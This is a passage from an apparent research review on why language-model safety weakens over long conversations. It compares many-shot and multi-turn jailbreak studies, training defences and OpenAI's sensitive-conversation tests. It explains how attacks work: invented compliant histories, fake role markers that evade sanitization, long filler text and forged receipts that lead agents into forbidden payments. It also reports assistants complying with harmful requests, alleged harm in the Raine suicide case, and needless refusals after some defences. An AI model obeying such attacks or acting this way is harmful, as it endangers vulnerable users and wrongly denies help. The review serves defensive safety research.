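| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% | 10.5% |

Doubling C gives the best protection against a four-shot attack but the worst against a long one. Only raising K caps the probability of the harmful reply, at 13.5%. This example suits a one-word reply. Any exact wording of a reply several paragraphs long is very unlikely, so Anil and colleagues also used a classifier to count how often the model complied.

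The same kind of curve describes in-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions and logic puzzles. This suggests that the attack and the useful ability share a mechanism, and that a defence that suppresses the attack could also damage the ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples.

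### Training on attacks of up to ten shots

Ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, made Claude models more resistant at the start of an attack but did not reduce the exponent. Anil and colleagues then trained a model against the attack itself, using supervised fine-tuning on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots, and tested it on attacks of up to 30. As training went on, zero-shot resistance rose, but the exponent barely changed and K did not change significantly.

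Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten shots, and penalised harmful replies. The model's initial resistance improved again, but added shots still weakened it at the same rate as before. Raising the share of these attacks to half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference.

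Anil and colleagues concede that a higher C might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, because the attacker could run out of room for more shots. They doubt that this protection would last, since a many-shot attack needs fewer shots when combined with another jailbreak.

This is the closest published experiment to the main question, because the model was trained to reply safely after short histories and tested on longer ones. The ten-shot limit in training may not explain the apparent failure to carry over to longer attacks, because extra exchanges also weakened the model's resistance at lengths covered by the training. If the limit had caused the problem, the curve should have become flat up to about ten shots and started to fall after that. Instead, the slope stayed roughly the same as before across the whole range, including attacks of ten shots or fewer. The training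 method itself may have been unable to change the slope.

Training on short examples looks more promising against a different kind of attack, adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five open models to refuse despite such suffixes. Training with suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

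They also analysed a much simpler model that learns regression problems from examples, some of which an attacker has altered. For that model they proved a limit on the error that depends on

√M_test / M_train

where M is the number of altered examples. By this rule, an attack four times as long calls for training only twice as long. Applied to suffix tokens, the ratio for the longest tests is √120 / 20, or about 0.55. For Anil and colleagues' supervised model it is √30 / 10, which is also about 0.55. If the rule applied to many-shot attacks, ten-shot training should therefore have given some protection at 30 shots.

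In a sense it did, because a higher C with the same α makes harmful replies less likely at every length. Fu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed at each length, whereas Anil and colleagues asked how fast resistance falls as attacks get longer. The same training can help with one without helping with the other. The suffix experiments also don't show what happens with hundreds of exchanges, because a string of odd tokens contains no examples of behaviour for the model to copy.

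### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a much better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the earlier study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks in which the invented assistant either answered harmful questions (8 to 49 shots) or insulted the user (8 to 65 shots). The longest nearly filled their 8,192-token window. Every attack ended with a proper reply, and only that reply counted in the loss. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and some number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples.

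In half of the attacks, the invented conversation used the real markers that separate user and assistant messages. In the other half, it sat inside one user message and used made-up markers. An attacker would need made-up markers if a service removed the real ones from users' text, a defence known as input sanitization.

The researchers tested the model on attacks of up to 48 shots (28 for one of the sets). The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate when the attack used real markers. The shares from the other judge, GPT-4 Turbo, were all within three points of these.

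| Test set | Before training, 4 shots | Before training, longest attack | After training, longest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 97% | 79% | 96% |
| Insults, same source as training | 58% | 4% | 100% |

Training also weakened the effect of adding shots to attacks with made-up markers. Before training, resistance to these attacks fell as shots were added in all four sets. After training, it no longer fell in three of them, and in the first set the decline was about 40% smaller. Made-up markers were already a weak form of attack on this model. Even before training, the longest attacks of that kind failed almost every time on the three sets of harmful questions, perhaps because a small model has trouble reading unfamiliar markers.

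Ackerman and Panickssery then checked what the training had cost:

- On 200 harmless requests that look dangerous, the trained model refused needlessly less often than before. On 200 truly harmful ones, it refused at least as often.
- To test in-context learning, they gave the model up to 64 examples that turned strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. Its performance was essentially unchanged.
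- On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the average score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is within the noise.
- In long harmless conversations, judges who compared the two models' replies side by side preferred the original's, in one set by 53% to 22%. When they rated replies one at a time, they found both models equally appropriate.

Because resistance still declined in the first set, the researchers estimated that it would fail at about 256 (2⁸) shots, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Meta lists a window of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1. They could therefore have tested a 256-shot attack instead of extrapolating.

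The default settings of common tools are also poorly suited to training on such long examples. An attack with 49 shots in 8,192 tokens uses about 167 tokens per exchange. TRL's supervised trainer, which by default keeps the first 1,024 tokens, would keep about six exchanges and cut off the refusal at the end. If the loss covered all the assistant's replies, the model would train on about six harmful answers and no refusal. In a related experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery deliberately included some of the invented assistant's replies in the loss along with the final refusal. This flattened the curves very effectively, but they dropped the method as too dangerous because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

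### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything besides the number of shots, so their results don't establish that ten shots were too few and 49 were enough.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Attacks in training | Up to 10 shots | 8 to 49 or 65 shots |
| Longest test | 30 shots for the supervised model | 48 shots |
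| Test goes beyond training lengths | Yes, to three times the length | No |
| Made-up markers in training | None described | In half of the attacks |
| Training signal | Harmless example replies, or scores for the model's own replies | The final reply of each attack, plus ordinary conversations |

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up markers, reporting that without such examples the trained model does not generalise beyond its training set. A model trained on many different markers may learn to treat any conversation quoted inside a user's message as the user's writing rather than a record of its own behaviour. It would then have less reason to copy the invented assistant, however often that assistant complied.

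The two papers' methods of measuring the slope could also matter. Anil and colleagues estimated α and K separately. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, and over a limited range a higher K can look just like a smaller α. Either change would be welcome, since Anil and colleagues say that an effective defence must raise K or reduce α. But a curve that looks flat up to 48 shots could still fall with more shots.

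Most importantly, the successful study included no tests beyond the lengths used in training. It shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of up to about 50 shots by training on attacks in the same range. This doesn't establish that longer training examples protect better at 200 shots, or that ten-shot examples with made-up markers would have failed. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same mix of attacks, with examples capped at 10 shots for one and 50 for the other, and test both on attacks of 5 to 250 shots. A second pair, trained without made-up markers, would show how much the markers contribute.

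### Llama 3 and more recent models

Meta adopted targeted training early. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it describes adding supervised examples in which the assistant behaves safely after a history full of unsafe behaviour. Meta says this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in needless refusals. In its test, the final request was unrelated to the invented exchanges before it. Meta doesn't say how many exchanges were in the training examples, so it is unclear whether short examples protected against long attacks or the examples were long themselves.

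Meta's published test results are for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version was still vulnerable. It gave inappropriate replies to 44% of the longest attacks in Ackerman and Panickssery's first test set, and it was the tuned model that failed to resist the attacks in Arora and colleagues' experiment. Meta says its smaller models needed a larger share of safety data than its larger ones. The training may have worked better at 405 billion parameters, or Meta's benchmark may have been easier than the outside tests.

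Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, also compared the 8-billion-parameter model before and after tuning, with up to 128,000 tokens of context. Tuning made it better at resisting harmful examples but more vulnerable after harmless ones, a result discussed with the rival explanations in the next section. For 2024 models, when the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law fitted to the early part of such a curve would poorly predict the rest.

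Larger commercial models from 2024 and 2025 resisted many-shot attacks much better, but were still open to attacks that unfold over several turns. These are Chen and colleagues' success rates on HarmBench requests, without added defences:

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
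| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The paper labels these as 32-shot results, but its separate test of attack length gives the same figure for Llama at 64 shots and for Qwen at 256. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 became somewhat more vulnerable as attacks got longer, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted invented exchanges much better than they resisted an attacker who responds to what they write. A low many-shot rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay safe in a long adversarial dialogue.

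Training on multi-turn attacks also gives some protection against many-shot attacks. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods, MTSA and MUSE. MTSA lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE lowered it to 25.0%. MUSE also made the model refuse more harmless requests, raising its refusal rate on one test from 9% to 28%.

The plain form of the attack has become weaker still. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples once raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87%, while harmful examples in direct question-and-answer form never worked on GPT-5.4. The same content in another format worked 58% of the time, so GPT-5.4 was not immune to harmful examples in general. The paper is about prompts with few examples, so the failure of the direct form doesn't rule out success with hundreds. A search in *AI Security Leaderboard*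 also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models described earlier, but it was not specifically about many-shot attacks.

### How invented exchanges differ from a real dialogue

In a many-shot attack, the attacker invents a history of harmful exchanges, including the assistant's replies, and supplies it all at once. In a real conversation, the model writes its own replies, so a history of 256 harmful exchanges would mean it had already failed 256 times. When Anil and colleagues published their study, the basic form of the attack needed a programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert an invented history.

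The exchanges in an attack are also independent of one another. The final request is just as harmful without them, so a model that ignored them would refuse correctly. In the dialogue about the former partner, however, the model has to use an early message to recognise that a harmless-looking question is dangerous. Training a model to disregard what comes before a harmful request could help against the attack and do nothing for that dialogue. For the same reason, the only conversational task in LongSafetyBench, the test that Huang and colleagues used on models trained with their LongSafety data, is weak evidence about safety in ordinary long conversations.

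Real dialogues usually stay on a few subjects, which may limit how far one bad reply affects the next. Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 did not help with deception after invented exchanges about discrimination alone, but did after invented exchanges on many subjects other than deception. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied subjects on the newer models they tested, so staying on a few subjects may not protect all models.

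A long history can also show the model refusing. Ackerman and Panickssery gave both versions of their Llama model long conversations in which the assistant refused a series of harmful requests from a user. Neither version then gave a truly inappropriate reply, even though the original model often complied when the history showed compliance. In these tests, the content of the earlier replies mattered far more than their number. Meta's testers found that once Llama 3 had begun to produce harmful content in a live conversation, it often had difficulty recovering, and they expected the problem to become more common as context windows grew.

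## Length, history and repeated attempts as rival explanations

A model that refuses a harmful request in turn 1 and complies in turn 40 may do so for at least four reasons:

- The text before the reply is long, and the model is less reliable after long text of any kind.
- The history contains harmful requests or the model's own compliant replies, and the model continues in the same vein.
- The user has had 40 chances to get a bad reply instead of one.
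- The request in turn 40 is different from the one in turn 1.

Training on fragments could plausibly cause failures that come from a dialogue's length or history. It doesn't affect how many attempts a user gets, and it matters for a reworded request only if the new wording depends on earlier turns. Most attacks involve all four factors, so a decline in safety over a dialogue doesn't show which one is responsible.

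### One request after four histories

Suppose researchers write a harmful request that makes sense by itself, and always send it in the same words. In one condition, it opens the conversation. In the others, it follows 20 turns of equal total length, in which the assistant has answered harmless questions, refused harmful requests, or complied with them. The researchers count only replies to the final request. The explanations predict different rates of compliance:

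| Explanation | After harmless turns | After refusals | After compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Higher than with no history | Higher | Higher |
| Content of the history | About the same | Lower | Higher |
| More attempts | The same | The same | The same |
| Changed request | The same | The same | The same |

The last two rows are identical because each conversation contributes one reply and the wording never changes. Two more tests would separate them. To measure the effect of attempts alone, researchers could send the original request in many fresh conversations and count a success if any reply complies. They could also take the last message of a real attack, fill in anything it refers to from earlier in the conversation, and send it on its own. Published experiments cover parts of this design, but with different models and requests.

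### Fifty-one turns of pressure

The longest experiment on declining safety is in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, by Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis. They tested three open models on two harmful aims, one involving medical advice that should come from a clinician and the other weapon construction. A second copy of the tested model played the user and kept pursuing the aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

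In the short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, which produced a tree of 2,048 conversations. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and aim. They also ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination, without branching. Their "depth" counts messages, so depth 11 is the assistant's reply in turn 6 and depth 101 is its reply in turn 51. The table shows the share of safe replies:

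| Model and aim | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, 67% to 75% of the total decline had happened by turn 6. If length were the main cause, it would be odd for the first five additional turns to account for more of the decline than the next 45.

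Extra attempts alone can't produce this decline, because each reply counts separately. But the conversations continued after the first failure, so attempts and history could produce it together, as in the earlier example of lasting failures. With a 5% chance of a first failure in each turn and no recovery, the share of safe replies would fall from 74% in turn 6 to 7% in turn 51.

The real curves flatten more than this. If Llama's risk of turning unsafe had been constant and it had never recovered, its share of safe replies would have fallen from 61% in turn 6 to under 1% by turn 51, but the actual figure was 44%. Either the models often recovered, or some conversations were much more resistant than others. The share of safe replies isn't enough to tell which happened, and Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests also measure the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery afterwards.

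Salmani and Lewis examined whether the user's messages were becoming less safe. In the long conversations, the share of user messages that Llama Guard labelled safe generally rose, and after depths 30 to 40 it was near or above half much of the time. Meanwhile, the assistant's replies became less safe. If only the latest message mattered, safer messages should have led to safer replies, so they suggest that earlier requests and concessions were influencing the model.

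The user's messages became safer, which is good evidence that the requests did not simply become more blatant, but they may still have changed in other ways. Once an assistant has started to give harmful help, the user can ask it to continue in words that look harmless, as happens in Crescendo. The assistant's failures could therefore have caused the user's messages to become safer.

The study also uses only two starting prompts and one automated judge, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may affect the judge's scores. The same model plays both attacker and assistant, so neither side is more capable, but the model's weaknesses affect both. Salmani and Lewis describe the result as a decline under sustained pressure and don't attribute it to length alone.

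### The repeated-attempts objection

An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, even if the model never becomes easier to attack. Yang and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that repeated single-turn attempts recover much of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks.

Some published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates are about as large as repeated attempts alone would produce. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack, reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. The paper attributes the gap to gradual steering and an erosion of the model's defences. But if each attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time, so these two figures alone are not evidence that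 the conversation added anything.

Rising curves of cumulative success over a conversation are no better as evidence, because, as *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) points out, they can't fall.

Measured success rates can also depend heavily on how researchers count successes. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many attacks on five models under two rules. The first rule judged only the final reply, while the second counted a success if any reply in the first ten turns qualified. For GOAT, an attack in which a model chooses among several strategies as it goes, the average success rate was 17.6% under the first rule and 63.0% under the second. The gap also suggests that the models often gave a harmful reply and later one that no longer served the attacker's goal, so earlier compliance evidently doesn't always make a model keep complying.

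#### Why ten attempts may be worth less than 65%

The calculation above assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts succeed on only 45% of requests, because more attempts don't help with the half that never work. In general, if θ is the chance of success for a particular request,

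success after N attempts = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ᴺ

where the average is over all the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation in θ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that still resist then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are nearly immune. The many-shot power law has a similar form, although here no examples accumulate in the prompt.

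In attacks on real models, a calculation from the average success rate can overstate what repeated attempts achieve. The attacker in *SEMA-Auto*, trained specifically against GPT-5.4, succeeded on 53.5% of HarmBench tasks with one conversation each and 91.8% with ten. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten conversations would have succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. A fair test of the repeated-attempts explanation therefore needs actual repeated attempts on the same requests.

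#### What happens when researchers limit the attempts

Zhang and colleagues measured part of this effect in MT-JailBench. They ran five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 messages to the model, then again with at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. These are the success rates on GPT-5, by each attack's own standard of success:

| Attack | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages, no fresh starts |
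| --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |

Three of the attacks lost between 43% and 57% of their success when their search budget was reduced. Crescendo lost none, and its results on three other models changed by at most five percentage points. Foot-in-the-Door also kept its high success rate, but that rate came mostly from a lenient judge. With the larger search budget, its success on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when three judges had to agree.

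Crescendo's stability shows that it doesn't depend on many fresh starts, but ten messages still give an attacker several chances. Much of its strength seems to come from adapting each message to the conversation. X-Teaming, which also does this, was its closest rival under strict conditions. The methods for revising a failed message or choosing when to go back mattered less. A simple count of attempts is therefore incomplete, because an attempt that builds on the model's last reply is worth more than another blind one.

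Elaborate conversation plans may add little. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy with runs that each used a different planned strategy, and both eventually reached similar success rates. An attack that combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and backtracking beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Both results fit the view that successful attacks combine well-chosen messages with efficient use of attempts.

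#### Attacks that do nearly as well in one turn

In some settings, a well-optimised single message works almost as often as a conversation. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to talk another into misusing its tools. The attacker's success rate on the hardest tasks peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns, and at 73.1% with one turn and a larger text allowance. Both versions settled on messages of about 70 tokens, so the single-turn attacker was not making up for fewer turns with a longer argument.

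In a similar comparison in *SEMA-Auto*, Feng and colleagues varied how harmful a reply had to be before the attacker learned to stop. The attacker used 1.02 turns on average with a lower threshold and 2.47 with the highest, but the final scores for harmful replies were nearly the same. Even in the main tests, half of the successful conversations took no more than two turns. In attacks this short, conversation length is unlikely to affect the model much.

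Ha, Kim and colleagues (*M2S*) rewrote existing multi-turn attacks as single structured prompts, and the attacks remained effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues had similarly found that merging a Crescendo conversation into one message made little difference. The content of the conversation seems to matter more than its division into turns. But a merged prompt still contains the misleading context, so the *M2S* result shows that an attacker can sometimes deliver the history all at once. It doesn't in itself support the repeated-attempts objection.

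The advantage of multiple turns may also come from a small part of a test set. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make forbidden payments. A technique using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other five categories together produced nine successes in one format and 18 in the other, out of more than 30,000 attempts each. Nearly all of the effect came from one technique, although an overall comparison would have suggested that conversation generally weakens the agents.

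### Changing the history but not the request

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the four-history test. Its framework, STAR, uses a second model to reword a harmful request, frame it with a professional role, and continue the conversation for up to seven turns. Whenever the tested model refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the history with a harmless reply. This keeps earlier refusals from influencing the model, but part of the history is then invented.

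The STAR attack succeeded on 94.0% of requests from one test set against Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues then removed the accumulated history, which turned the attack into a series of single-turn queries. They report that the success rate fell by 25.5%, to 68.5% if they mean percentage points or about 70% if they mean a relative drop.

Repeated single-turn attempts therefore achieved about three quarters of the original success rate, which supports much of the objection. But they left about 30% of the requests unanswered, compared with 6% for the full attack, so conversation history made a large difference on the requests where repetition failed. Wording also affected success, which fell by 17.8% without the professional role and by 11.6% without the softer rewording.

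Next, Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed what came before it:

- Shuffling the earlier turns substantially reduced compliance, although the content was the same.
- Shortening each earlier turn to 30% or 50% of its text also reduced compliance.
- Keeping only the last two turns worked less well for the attacker than keeping only the last one.
- Inserting a refusal reduced compliance wherever it appeared, with the strongest effect late in the history or in place of the first turn.

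The repeated-attempts and changed-request explanations both predict that editing the history will have no effect, so they can't fully explain the results. Length can't explain the effect of shuffling, and adding a refusal makes the model safer even though it slightly lengthens the history. The results fit the content explanation best. However, if the original histories came from successful attacks, almost any change might reduce compliance, because the attacker had tuned them to work. Starting with randomly chosen histories, including those from failed attacks, would avoid this problem.

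Li and colleagues also measured how strongly Llama's internal representations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The value was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and slightly below zero after the third. Almost all of the drop came after the first turn, in which the model received the reworded request and the professional role. This suggests that the changed request mattered more than accumulated history. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the internal measurements cover only one of them.

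#### After one refusal

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5, with much shorter histories. Door-in-the-face is a sales tactic in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. The researchers sent the same smaller request by itself and after three kinds of earlier turn.

All nine models were less likely to comply with the smaller request after answering a harmless question. After refusing a request on an unrelated subject, seven models complied less often, but the two largest Opus models complied more often. Every model complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after the harmless question or the unrelated refusal.

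So refusals in the history don't always make a model more cautious, although the simple content explanation predicts they would. A request can look more acceptable when the user seems to have compromised. The experiment did not include an unrelated harmless turn, so it can't separate the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of changing the subject. Because it used only one earlier turn, it also can't show whether 20 refusals would have the same effect.

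### Long harmless text

The length explanation makes a clear prediction: enough harmless text should weaken a model's safety. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested this by placing long educational passages after a harmful request. The passages were about the same general subject but contained no harmful content or answer. On 80 HarmBench tasks, they changed the attack success rate as follows:

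| Model | No added text | With long harmless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral refused less often with more text, but it also became worse at carrying out the harmful tasks, so its success rate fell slightly.

On the tested model, a few long attempts also worked better than many short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Shah and colleagues fixed the number of tokens the attacker could send and calculated the result separately for each request, which avoids the problem with averages described above. With 10,000 tokens, the best choice was to add about 1,000 tokens of harmless text to each attempt, which allowed about nine attempts instead of 100. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was to add 10,000, which allowed about five.

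Two other results make it harder to apply this to conversations. Irrelevant text had much less effect than text on the same subject, so length was not the only factor. The attack also worked best with the request at the beginning and much less well with the request at the end, which is where the latest request in a dialogue always comes. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers put user requests last to make long prompts safer.

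Kim and colleagues put the request at the end, after up to 128,000 tokens of examples or other text. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, harmless question-and-answer pairs raised attack success about as much as harmful ones, and more for Llama models. Meaningless filler also raised it, as did a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times. At a given length, the number of examples made little difference. These results favour length over harmful content as the explanation, but the tests also opened with a malicious instruction that assigned the model a secret role. With an ordinary instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the text approached the models' maximum length.

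Fine-tuning may have contributed to the effect, since Llama-3.1-8B was good at resisting attacks that used harmless examples until Meta tuned it. Perhaps a model trained to be helpful keeps answering after a long run of answered questions. But that wouldn't explain why meaningless text also works, and Kim and colleagues leave the cause open.

In other models, the effect of length on refusals varies. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two figures for where it ended, about 10% and half its original level. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

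The agents also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on these fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that safety training didn't cause some of the additional refusals. A confused model may fail to recognise a harmful task, or it may refuse because it can't make sense of the input. Performance declined more slowly when the extra text came before the task, as it would in a conversation.

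### Which causes longer training dialogues could address

If a model becomes less safe after any long text, developers can train it on safety examples that follow long harmless text. Such data is easy to produce because the text doesn't have to be a real conversation. The LongSafety experiment described earlier gives this approach limited support, since restoring long contexts to the training examples improved results on long tests by four or five points. Some models refuse more as the text gets longer, so the data would also need harmless requests after long text, with helpful answers.

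If a harmful history is the cause, developers would need training dialogues in which an assistant complies with a harmful request and then recovers, because a long dialogue in which the assistant always behaves well doesn't teach a model what to do after a mistake. These dialogues might not have to be very long. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, at least two thirds of the decline came within six turns, and in STAR the largest internal change came after one turn. Training dialogues of six to ten turns would cover much of the range where the damage happened, which examples cut to a single turn would miss. The section on whole conversations covers a separate reason to train on the model's own conversations, which is that mistakes can build on one another.

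Training on longer dialogues reduces the risk from repeated attempts only if it makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, reducing the success rate from 10% to 1% per attempt would reduce the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 65% to just under 10%. Single-turn training could also achieve this reduction. A service can also limit the number of attempts by ending conversations or restricting accounts after repeated harmful requests.

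When the request itself has changed and the new wording is recognisably harmful on its own, developers can add it to single-turn training data. If the new request only asks the assistant to extend its last answer, as with Crescendo, training examples that include a few earlier turns may be enough. The dialogue about the former partner needs examples that go back 27 turns to the threat, and none of the experiments above tests a connection over that distance.

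## Long conversations with no attacker

In nearly all the tests so far, including the one where safety declined over 101 messages, somebody was trying to get harmful help. Most people who talk to an assistant for hours are not doing that, but some are in distress, become attached to the assistant or start to believe false things. An assistant can fail these people even if they never make a request it should refuse.

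### What safe behaviour means here

Refusal still matters, because a suicidal person may ask for instructions. But the assistant also has to notice signs of risk, avoid confirming false beliefs and point the person to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists similar goals for ChatGPT and adds that the model should support users' relationships with other people.

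Supporting a person can conflict with avoiding reinforcement of their delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes what clinicians call non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging a person's fear or pain without agreeing with the delusion behind it. A reply can sound warm and supportive yet strengthen a dangerous belief. A blunt correction avoids that but may drive the person away.

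Experts also disagree about which replies are good. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. A 95% score on an automated test in this area therefore mostly shows how well a model follows its developer's guidelines, which some clinicians would have written differently.

### OpenAI's statement and the Raine lawsuit

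Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, they allege that over several months ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from letting his parents know what he was thinking. He was using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

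The allegations remain unproven. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). Most recently, in August, the court appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

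OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued the company. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period.

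OpenAI can see real conversations, so its statement is good evidence that such failures happen outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about how often or why they happen, because OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how many messages it takes for failures to appear or how long its training examples were.

"Degrade" is also slightly misleading, because the history changes during a conversation but the model's parameters don't. Any of the explanations in the previous section could account for the pattern, and nobody can tell from the statement whether fragment training contributed.

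The model may also never receive the early messages. If someone talks to ChatGPT for months, their messages are spread over many separate chats, and the history the model sees in March may not include a remark from January. Training on longer dialogues would not help with messages the model doesn't have.

### OpenAI's later measurements

Two months later, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5, its default model at the time. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. In conversations where users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the new version was safer than the old one and its safety held up better as the conversation got longer.

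The announcement doesn't define reliability. If it means that 95% of replies were safe, and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would have no failures. The result is far better if it means that 95% of whole conversations were safe. Either way, the test overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty.

Some of OpenAI's tests also start from conversations in which past models have already given bad replies. OpenAI describes these conversations as typically very long in its safety report for GPT-5.1. Like other replayed histories, they can't show whether the new model would have made the same mistakes.

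In 2026 OpenAI reported tests with a live simulated user, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes as realistic but adversarial. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
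| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
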